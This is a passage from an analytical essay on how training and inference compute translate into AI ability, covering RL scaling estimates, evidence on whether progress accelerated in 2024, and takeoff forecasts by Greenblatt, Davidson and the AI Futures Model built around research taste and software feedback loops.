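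To include pretraining, Ord added an estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, a developer would need a millionfold increase in RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations.

The millionfold figure depends heavily on the middle step. Ord cites Jones's experiments with Hex as one source for that step, but Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in compute during play. Two tenfold increases in training would therefore replace about a 225-fold increase, not a 1,000-fold one. The table shows how this changes the result.

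| Estimate used | Inference equal to 100× pretraining | RL equal to 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rounded figure | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Jones's figure for Hex | 225× | about 50,000× |

Either amount of RL would be extremely expensive for a company that already spends as much on RL as on pretraining. The two amounts differ 20-fold because one number, which is based partly on a board game, was rounded.

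Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often a cheaper way to improve results than extra RL, at least on tasks that a model can already do with enough thinking. But it advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the original charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from only a few points. RL methods have also probably improved since o3. In small experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a better method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, which would eliminate the difference between RL and inference in Ord's comparison.

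The amount of inference needed for a given result also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. An exchange rate in tokens would therefore be out of date within months.

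A member of the AI Futures Project objected on different grounds that no practical amount of inference would let GPT-4o catch up with GPT-5 on METR's longer tasks. By Ord's rates, the 4 OOMs that the project counts between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would equal 6 OOMs of inference if they all came from pretraining, or 2 if they all came from RL.

This limits where Ord's rates apply but doesn't refute them. On an exam such as the AIME, a weaker model can often reach the right answer by thinking for longer, so a conversion makes sense. On long projects, the older model may lose track of the task however many tokens it has. Takeoff forecasts are mostly about long projects.

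### Why the exchange rate changes

Even if researchers had perfect data, they might not find a fixed exchange rate. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves during RL. For a given model and set of training problems, an S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited compute. The model gets halfway from R₀ to A at C_mid, and B controls how steeply it improves. With B equal to 1, four successive tenfold increases centred on C_mid would supply about 8%, 41%, 41% and 8% of the possible gain. Someone who measured only the middle of the curve would see a nearly constant gain from each tenfold increase and expect it to continue.

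Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared methods after a short run could pick one with a lower ceiling. As with effective compute, the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value if a new method exceeds the old method's ceiling.

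The ceilings apply to a fixed model and fixed problems, so a developer can raise them by improving the model or the problems. The researchers also used their curve to predict the second half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from the first half. The prediction was close, which suggests that RL can be fairly predictable within a single run, even if one number can't summarise its returns.

Pretraining affects the returns to RL too. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, because they could afford to train many small models from scratch. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted this equation:

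R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles a model solves on its first try, L is its pretraining loss, C is its RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. The important term is g, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. Models with more pretraining started RL at a higher level and also learned faster from it.

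A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore improves a well-pretrained model more than a poorly pretrained one. The best share of compute for RL also changed as total compute grew, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

The relative value of RL and pretraining compute also depended on how Shen and colleagues scored the puzzles. RL greatly improved the models' first answers but did much less to raise the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right. By the second measure, adding compute to pretraining often helped more. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes brought out good moves that the model had been very unlikely to make, but it also strengthened some of the model's existing preferences for wrong moves.

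These models had at most a billion parameters, and chess is a much narrower subject than language. The researchers also found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to chess, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

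### From o1-preview to o3

Greenblatt avoided converting between kinds of compute by comparing reasoning models with each other. In the same Redwood Research post that gives his estimate of 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude, he reports that o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, an early version, on both Codeforces and the AIME. He also reports that o3 was about 1 SD better than o1.

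OpenAI's figures support a tenfold increase in RL compute between o1 and o3. Greenblatt thought a similar increase between o1-preview and o1 was plausible, but had no figure for it. The result is 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute, which matches his estimate from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Greenblatt doesn't give the percentiles behind the comparison. OpenAI put o1 at the 89th percentile on Codeforces, which is 1.2 SDs above the median. If o1-preview were one SD below o1 and o3 one SD above it, o1-preview would be at the 59th percentile and o3 at almost the 99th. The share of contestants ahead of the model would fall from 41% to 11% to 1.3%, so the second step would improve its rank by a larger factor than the first. Greenblatt says the actual gaps fit equal steps in SDs better than equal improvements in rank.

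This rate and his earlier estimate define an OOM differently, so their agreement means less than it seems to. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an OOM meant ten times the effective compute of the whole model, but for the reasoning models it means ten times the RL, including any gains from better RL methods, with pretraining much the same. The next table converts Greenblatt's 1 SD into a rate per OOM of total training compute, assuming that every tenfold increase in RL adds 1 SD.

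| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute | SDs per OOM of total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold (0.04 OOMs) | 27 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold (0.26 OOMs) | 3.9 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold (0.74 OOMs) | 1.4 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. On those figures, OpenAI would have gained one SD from 9% more training compute, a rate that no company could sustain. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same improvement requires 5.5 times as much total training compute.

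The starting point is uncertain. Epoch AI has also estimated o3's RL at 10% of its pretraining compute, but Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that o3's RL took about as much GPU time as pretraining GPT-4. If he was right, the second row better describes the step from o1 to o3, and the rate falls from 27 SDs per OOM to about 4, although the models' abilities are the same in either case.

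A larger difficulty is that both tests are in areas where OpenAI had concentrated its RL. Both kinds of problem are easy to check automatically, because AIME answers are whole numbers and contest programs can be run on test cases. Greenblatt noted in the 2025 post that recent methods had brought very large gains in maths and competition programming that didn't seem to transfer as well to other areas.

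The gains appear to vary by skill. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks. Reasoning seemed to help little with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found minimal gains from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. For those skills, the standard deviations gained per tenfold increase in RL compute could be close to zero.

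On most other benchmarks, however, reasoning models did better by more than 5 percentage points. But benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear answers, where RL is most effective. Developers have been working on methods for answers that are harder to check, so the difference between subjects may shrink.

On Ho and colleagues' scores, which roughly reflect average performance across many benchmarks, o3 is 0.23 points above o1, a difference equal to about 0.6 OOMs of ordinary training compute. At the 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM that Greenblatt found for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that would be a gain of 0.5 to 0.7 SDs, compared with 1 SD on the AIME and Codeforces. The estimate depends on several uncertain numbers, but a smaller average gain is what one would expect if gains were largest in the subjects OpenAI trained on.

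The same scores suggest that RL adds more than Ord's conversion implies. By his figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute should be worth only a third of an OOM of pretraining compute, or about a twofold increase. The gain from o1 to o3 was 0.6 OOMs, or a fourfold increase. Better RL methods and longer reasoning may account for some of the difference.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI finds that progress accelerated when companies adopted reasoning training, as it should have if the training produced large gains for little compute. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for others. The trend for reasoning models runs from o1-mini in September 2024, at 136.6, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 162.5. The trend for other models runs from GPT-4, at 126.2, to GPT-4.5, at 137.6.

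Reasoning models also started from a higher level. In mid-September 2024, their trend line was about 4.7 points above the one for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the older pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures, comparing eight curves by how well each predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall for the capabilities index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and a combined maths score. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it sped up at a single moment.

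The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that companies haven't aimed their RL at this kind of work. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

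Critics attribute part of the acceleration to the choice of tests. The three measures that show it consist largely of maths and programming, where RL works best. Lewis's finding that benchmarks since 2024 have steeper slopes adds to this suspicion. METR's results are harder to explain by a changing mix of benchmarks, because METR measures how long its tasks take people. But those tasks are also mostly software, so they can't show whether progress sped up in fields such as legal advice.

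Analysts also disagree about whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that the index's growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year around April 2024, five months before o1's release. The 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, ended before o1 came out. The same analysis dated a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without step-by-step reasoning are on it.

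The newer index data contain a similar puzzle. The best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. By the release of GPT-4.5, less than 11 months later, it had risen another 10 points, a rate of about 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a slow period with one almost as fast as the trend for reasoning models.

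The scores of early models are uncertain by several points, so the slow period may not have been quite that slow. Still, something other than reasoning training seems to have sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies made several changes within a few months, including more RL in post-training and more compute at inference, and that its division of models into two groups is imperfect.

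Another possibility is that RL gave progress a one-time boost. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, thought that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time had jumped as companies scaled up RL, then gone back to growing at its earlier rate after o3. The capabilities index shows no such slowdown. It rose about 13 points a year between o3, which scored 147.1, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5.

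By mid-August 2026, no later model in Epoch AI's data had scored higher than Fable 5, so the record was about 2 points below the trend line. That was within the 90% prediction interval, and two months without a new record is too short to show a slowdown.

The continued rise doesn't settle how well RL scales. Ord expected a further tenfold or hundredfold increase in RL to bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before the cost became prohibitive, and the rise may just be those jumps. He also wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, so some of the latest gains probably came from pretraining.

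If ability rises faster per year, either effective compute is growing faster or each OOM of it is adding more ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart on the current index, so Ho and colleagues' 0.39 points per OOM is equivalent to about 9 index points. If that rate stayed constant, growth in effective compute rose from 0.7 OOMs a year to 1.6. But Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that effective compute was growing 16-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs. If it grew at that pace throughout, each OOM went from adding 5 index points to adding 12.

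Both descriptions fit the same scores. In the first, OOMs arrive faster and each adds as much ability as before. In the second, they arrive at the old pace, but each adds more than twice as much. A forecaster who combines the faster pace from the first with the larger gain per OOM from the second counts the acceleration twice, and would predict 19 points a year instead of 14.

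## Extending the rate beyond the best humans

Takeoff forecasts apply the ability rate to AI systems that have already matched the best human researchers and keep improving.

### Six OOMs in a year

Greenblatt's projection, in his post for Redwood Research, starts when AI systems have just taken over AI research. He guesses that a leading company could then run 20,000 copies of its model, each working 50 times as fast as a person. He gets 50 by multiplying factors of 5 for raw speed, 3 for working around the clock, 2 for better coordination and 2 for varying how much compute each step gets, then rounding down. Each copy would be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, which he puts at 0.5 SDs below the best. In other research fields, it would be 1 SD below the best human.

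His median forecast for the next year is 6 OOMs of effective compute. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, that adds 7.2 SDs, which would put the systems 6.7 SDs above the best human in AI research and 6.2 SDs above the best human in other fields. The table repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher rate. The last column assumes a profession of two million people, in which the best person is about 5 SDs above the median.

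| SDs per OOM | SDs gained over 6 OOMs | SDs above the best human, AI research | SDs above the best human, other research | SDs above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 7–7.5 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2–11.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.5 | 11 | 16–16.5 |

Greenblatt thinks human variation probably extends no further than 7 to 9 SDs above the median, at least without aggressive genetic engineering. At 0.5 SDs per OOM, the systems would therefore resemble a person who could conceivably exist. At 2 SDs per OOM, the gap between the systems and the best human would be more than twice the gap between the best human and the median.

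His other rule, that rank improves 20-fold per OOM, gives a result close to the first row. Over 6 OOMs, rank improves 64-million-fold, which is the difference between the tenth-best AI researcher and the best one across 6.4 million Earths. On a bell curve, that is only 2.4 SDs above the best human on one Earth. Measuring in ranks instead of SDs therefore lowers the projection about as much as cutting the rate from 1.2 to 0.5.

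The amount of labour is the same in every row. Greenblatt expects the 6 OOMs to allow roughly a thousand times as many copies, each running four times as fast. The company would then have 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion people. Even at the lowest rate, every copy would be a better researcher than anyone alive. For the middle row, Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that within a year these copies could achieve technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

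### Counting gaps between people

Greenblatt also describes a method that doesn't use compute. A forecaster first measures how long AI systems take to go from matching a company's median employee to matching its best few researchers. The forecaster then estimates how many years' worth of ordinary progress will happen in the first year of full automation, and divides that estimate by the measured time.

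In his example, going from the median employee's level to the best takes two years, and automated research delivers five years of progress in one. The systems would therefore improve by 2.5 "median to best" gaps in that year. If the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the median of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 above it, each gap is 3 SDs and the total gain is 7.5 SDs. This is close to the 7.2 from the compute method, but the agreement isn't evidence for either estimate, because the two-year figure is hypothetical.

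The crossing time also needs correcting because AI will probably already be speeding up research while it passes through the human range. A crossing that takes one calendar year might include three years of progress at the old pace. Five years of progress at the old pace would then cover only 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. Without the correction, a forecaster would count a whole gap for each year of progress and predict 15 SDs.

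The method's main advantage is that it replaces two uncertain quantities, effective compute and ability per OOM, with one that companies could measure. But they can't measure it until AI systems have nearly automated research. Even then, the units could fit badly, because an AI that improves from the level of the median employee to that of the best may gain different skills from those that separate the two employees.

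### Superintelligence as a multiple of human gaps

Some forecasters define superintelligence using the gap in ability between humans. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research supplement to *AI 2027*, begins with a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches a company's best human researcher but is faster and cheaper. A "superintelligent AI researcher" exceeds that human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. "Artificial superintelligence" must exceed the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

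With these definitions, the ability rate can be used to calculate how many OOMs separate the best human from superintelligence. If the best researcher at a company is 3.1 SDs above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is 6.2 SDs above the best researcher. Closing that gap would take 12.4 OOMs at 0.5 SDs per OOM, 5.2 at 1.2 and 3.1 at 2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimated how long the work would take human researchers with no help from AI and no increase in compute. Their median estimate was 19 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. For the step from there to artificial superintelligence, the median was 95 years, with an interval from 2.4 years to a million. They then divided these times by the speed-up they expected from AI, 25-fold for the superhuman researcher and 250-fold for the superintelligent one,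 which reduced the 95 years to a few months. They acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

In a very selective profession, the median is already close to the best, so a bar set at twice the gap between them is lower. The same forecasting group's later work therefore compares the best professional with a hypothetical median, the typical result if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job.

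### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced that later work, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. In it, the ability rate affects how quickly AI systems improve as well as how able they become. The forecasters expect any self-sustaining acceleration to come mainly from research taste, because extra coding labour helps less and less once a company runs short of compute for experiments.

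They start with people. A median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median (the 99.9th percentile) has a taste of 3.7, meaning that this person gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. The forecasters assume that every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out at about 1.5:

taste = 3.7^(s ÷ 3.1)

Here s is the number of SDs above the median. For an AI system, s rises by a fixed amount, k, with each OOM of effective compute. This k is the ability rate for research taste. Each OOM therefore multiplies taste by 3.7^(k ÷ 3.1), which is the same as 10^(0.18k). Taste is then effective compute, E, raised to a constant power:

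taste ∝ E^m, where m = k × log₁₀(3.7) ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.18k

At Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM, m is 0.22, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes taste about 1.7 times as good.

With a fixed stock of chips, effective compute grows only as fast as software improves. Better software produces AI systems with better taste, which then improve the software faster. But each further improvement is harder to find. The forecasters represent this with a number, β, which says how quickly research effort loses its effect as software efficiency, S, rises. If taste is the only thing improving, the two forces combine as follows:

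growth rate of software ∝ taste ÷ S^β ∝ S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, each improvement in software raises the growth rate, and progress keeps accelerating until it nears physical limits. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. If m is smaller, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

Under the same equation, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. In the forecasters' median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. That m implies a rate of about 1.35 SDs per OOM. The rate would have to be about 1.7 for the doubling time to stay constant.

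| SDs per OOM (k) | Taste after a tenfold increase in effective compute | m | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 times | 0.09 | 5.4 times |
| 1.2 | 1.7 times | 0.22 | 1.35 times |
| 1.35 (median case) | 1.8 times | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 1.7 | 2.1 times | 0.315 | the same |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 0.37 | 0.9 times |

Greenblatt's error bars and the forecasters' own both extend well to either side of the threshold. The forecasters estimated the rate from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various measures, then ran many simulations with different values for the rate, β and the spread of human taste. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the last, which is at least as fast as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* forecast. With the other numbers at their medians,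 that would require about 3.5 SDs per OOM. The forecasters say the new way of estimating this rate accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts.

Evidence about taste itself would be better than evidence from other skills, but the test by Baig and colleagues doesn't yet show a clear trend to extend.

### Why a higher rate counts twice

The first table in this section uses 6 OOMs for every rate. But if better researchers find improvements faster, a company with a higher ability rate would also get more OOMs in a year.

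Suppose that a rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM produces exactly 6 OOMs in the first year, and that research starts at the same speed whatever the rate. With β at 0.315, no new chips and taste as the only source of acceleration, the equation gives these results:

| SDs per OOM | Time to gain 6 OOMs | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 years | 3.9 OOMs, or 1.9 SDs |
| 1.2 | 1 year | 6 OOMs, or 7.2 SDs |
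| 2 | 4 months | No limit after about 8 months |

The last entry is impossible, and in practice software would run into physical limits first. But the effect also appears at lower rates. Cutting the rate from 1.2 to 0.5 reduces the first year's gain from 7.2 SDs to 1.9, rather than to 3 as in the earlier calculation. Because the systems start 0.5 SDs below the best human in AI research, they would end the year only 1.4 SDs above that level.

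Superintelligence could still arrive within a few years if the feedback loop slows, because a real company would keep buying chips. In half the simulations with Eli Lifland's numbers, AI took 5 years or less to go from an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff, to artificial superintelligence. Lifland's personal median was 2 years, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 1.5. Lifland also expected AI to speed up chip design and manufacturing, an effect the model leaves out, and thought companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

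A few months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This moves the predicted start of takeoff earlier, but a forecaster still needs the ability rate to predict how far takeoff would go.

### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson has estimated the relationship between compute and ability in several ways. In 2023 he measured ability by the share of cognitive tasks an AI could do, weighted by economic value, rather than in human SDs. His best guess was that training an AI that could do all of these tasks would take about 4 OOMs more effective compute than training one that could do 20% of them, with a range from 1 to 8. One argument for a small gap was that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could never do 20% of human tasks, a threefold increase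 in model size might be enough to cross the gap. With a matching increase in training data, that is about 1 OOM of compute.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to go from doing 20% of the work that people pay for to doing all of it in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman less than a year later. The percentage of paid work is easier to interpret than an SD, but it stops at 100%, so it can't measure how much better than people an AI becomes.

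In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden use Greenblatt's projection to picture a million-fold (6 OOM) increase in effective compute. Each resulting AI researcher would exceed the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top and a median expert. They assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company ranks 1,000th in the world, or 3 OOMs below the best. Six OOMs of compute improve rank by about 8 OOMs, which is about 2.7 times that gap.

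Their own forecast converts ability into an equivalent number of extra researchers. A reader asked whether this undervalued intelligence, since perhaps no number of average scientists could match a genius. Davidson replied that the conversion only has to work for small steps. A forecaster can ask how many average researchers would equal one slightly better researcher, then repeat. He also calculated that, under his median assumptions, each tenfold increase in effective compute would make research four times as fast.

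He then checked this against people. In the survey for *AI 2027*, researchers' answers implied that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. If each OOM improves rank 20-fold, a 1,000-fold difference in rank takes 2.3 OOMs. Spreading the 6.25-fold speed-up over 2.3 OOMs gives 2.2-fold per OOM. Davidson first got 1.5 because he used the gain from replacing a real company's mixed staff, and he corrected it after another commenter noticed.

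Davidson called the difference between 4 and 2.2 "fairly big" and said he might have given too much weight to smarter researchers. But he also had reasons to think 2.2 was too low. Greenblatt's rate leaves part of each OOM for extra copies and speed. Combined with his other assumptions, 2.2 also implied that a company would gain more from doubling the number of copies than from doubling the effective compute behind each one, which seemed wrong to him.

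In the AI Futures Model's terms, a 2.2-fold gain per OOM corresponds to an m of 0.34, just above the threshold of 0.315. The comparison is loose, since Davidson's figure covers the overall pace of research and m covers only taste. But it shows how much the result depends on the gap in taste between top and median researchers. If a top researcher's taste were 6.25 times the median's instead of 3.7 times, progress would need only about 1.2 SDs per OOM to sustain itself, instead of 1.7. Greenblatt's rate, which implies a slowdown under the 3.7 estimate, would then be almost exactly at the threshold.

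Davidson and Houlden think acceleration is somewhat more likely than not. Their model depends heavily on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and they estimate that it is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They give about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

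### How far software can improve

No one knows whether 6 OOMs of software progress will remain when AI automates research. Davidson and Houlden, both at Forethought, estimate that between 6 and 16 will. If only 6 remain, Greenblatt's projection would use up all of them, and progress would slow well before the year ended.

The estimate assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be worth about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 2 to 6 with allowance for uncertainty. The estimate allows another 4 to 10 OOMs for improving on the brain, which, for example, processes little data for its size and spends only part of each day learning anything relevant to AI research.

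A commenter asked why the model capped the gain in learning efficiency from better data at 300 times rather than 3 million. Davidson agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that he had probably understated the uncertainty. He defended the model as simple enough for readers to see how each guess affects the result. If the limits are much higher than he assumed, very large intelligence explosions become more likely.

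### What another SD is worth

Even if each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding the same number of standard deviations, the systems may not keep getting more useful at the same rate. Greenblatt says that beyond the best human, the standard deviations should stand for some underlying quality that follows a bell curve among people and that compute could push beyond any human level, but nobody has identified that quality.

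Greenblatt also expects diminishing returns in some fields. To judge how soon they would begin, he suggests comparing people who are 2 SDs above average with the very best. In AI research, the best seem to be far more productive than the median researcher at a large AI company, so returns don't appear to shrink near the top of the human range. But 6 SDs beyond the best human is further than the distance from the median to the best. He thinks returns could plausibly fall off steeply just beyond the human range, where this evidence ends.

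The AI Futures Model has a little evidence about the human part of the curve, from a survey of 12 people. It uses their answers to compare the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person was the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if the best of 100. That supports the model's formula, but the AI Futures Model advises taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt". The survey records only beliefs about researchers' taste and provides no evidence about taste above the human range.

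The formula soon gives large numbers beyond the best humans. A superintelligent AI researcher, 9.3 SDs above the median, would have 3.7³, or about 50 times, the median researcher's taste. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had no idea whether someone that far above the median would find research ideas 50 times as good. One of the forecasters replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so taste grows more slowly in practice than the simple formula predicts. The formula is meant mainly to approximate taste around the human range.

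Others expect returns to rise. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* suggests that about one SD of favourable brain design could separate Einstein from a great physics professor. The post considers it unlikely that merely doubling an AI's training compute would produce such a difference, and concludes that either abilities rise sharply near genius level or brains gain more from scale than today's networks do. The example is weak evidence because it depends on how many SDs above average Einstein was and how much of his success came from ability.

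A commenter on Davidson's paper made a better argument, which Davidson took seriously. The first AI smarter than everyone else could find many ideas that are easy for it but that no earlier researcher could have found. A person of average talent has no such advantage, because more talented people have already found the easy ideas. Davidson suggested testing this by checking whether the gap between the tenth-best researcher and the best is worth more than similar gaps lower down. If it is, a survey that compares only the median with the best will underestimate the gains beyond the human range.

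Taste may depend on experience as well as general ability. Another commenter described it as rules of thumb that researchers learn by seeing how experiments turn out, and that go out of date as the field moves on. In that case, an AI with far more effective compute might still have to wait for experiments before its taste improved. Taste would then rise more slowly than one would expect from compute alone, especially in a takeoff with a fixed number of chips.

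### Criticism of the model's inputs

The AI Futures Model's forecasters say that only some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. They found that the time from automated coder to artificial superintelligence is very sensitive to the ability rate for research taste. That time also depends on how much better top researchers are than median ones and how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research.

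One commenter noticed that slightly changing a setting for how quickly METR's time horizons grow lengthened the predicted period from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4, although the setting should mainly affect when the automated coder arrives. One of the forecasters suspected that the period grew because the automated coder arrived later, when companies' compute would be growing more slowly. To check, the forecaster delayed the automated coder to about the beginning of 2040 in two different ways, and both times superintelligence followed 4 years and 2 months later. This explains the result, but it also means that a guess about coding tasks can change the predicted length of takeoff by more than a year.

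The same commenter questioned the model's use of the average taste of a company's remaining researchers. The best few may matter much more because they set the direction for everyone else. The forecasters agreed that another way of combining taste might be better but said they had run out of time to change the model.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) proposes an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. It doesn't include superhuman research taste. AI speeds up research only by taking over tasks, which leaves people free to concentrate on the rest. If f is the share of tasks that AI can do and L is the amount of human labour, each remaining task gets:

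labour per remaining task = L ÷ (1 − f)

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can put ten times as much work into each of the others, and at 99%, a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore predict a large acceleration without deciding what an SD beyond the best human is worth.

But the forecaster still has to convert compute into ability. In METR's model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises, and the forecaster has to choose how steep the curve is. Davidson faced much the same question in 2023. He estimated that going from a fifth of the tasks to all of them would take between 10 and 100 million times as much compute.
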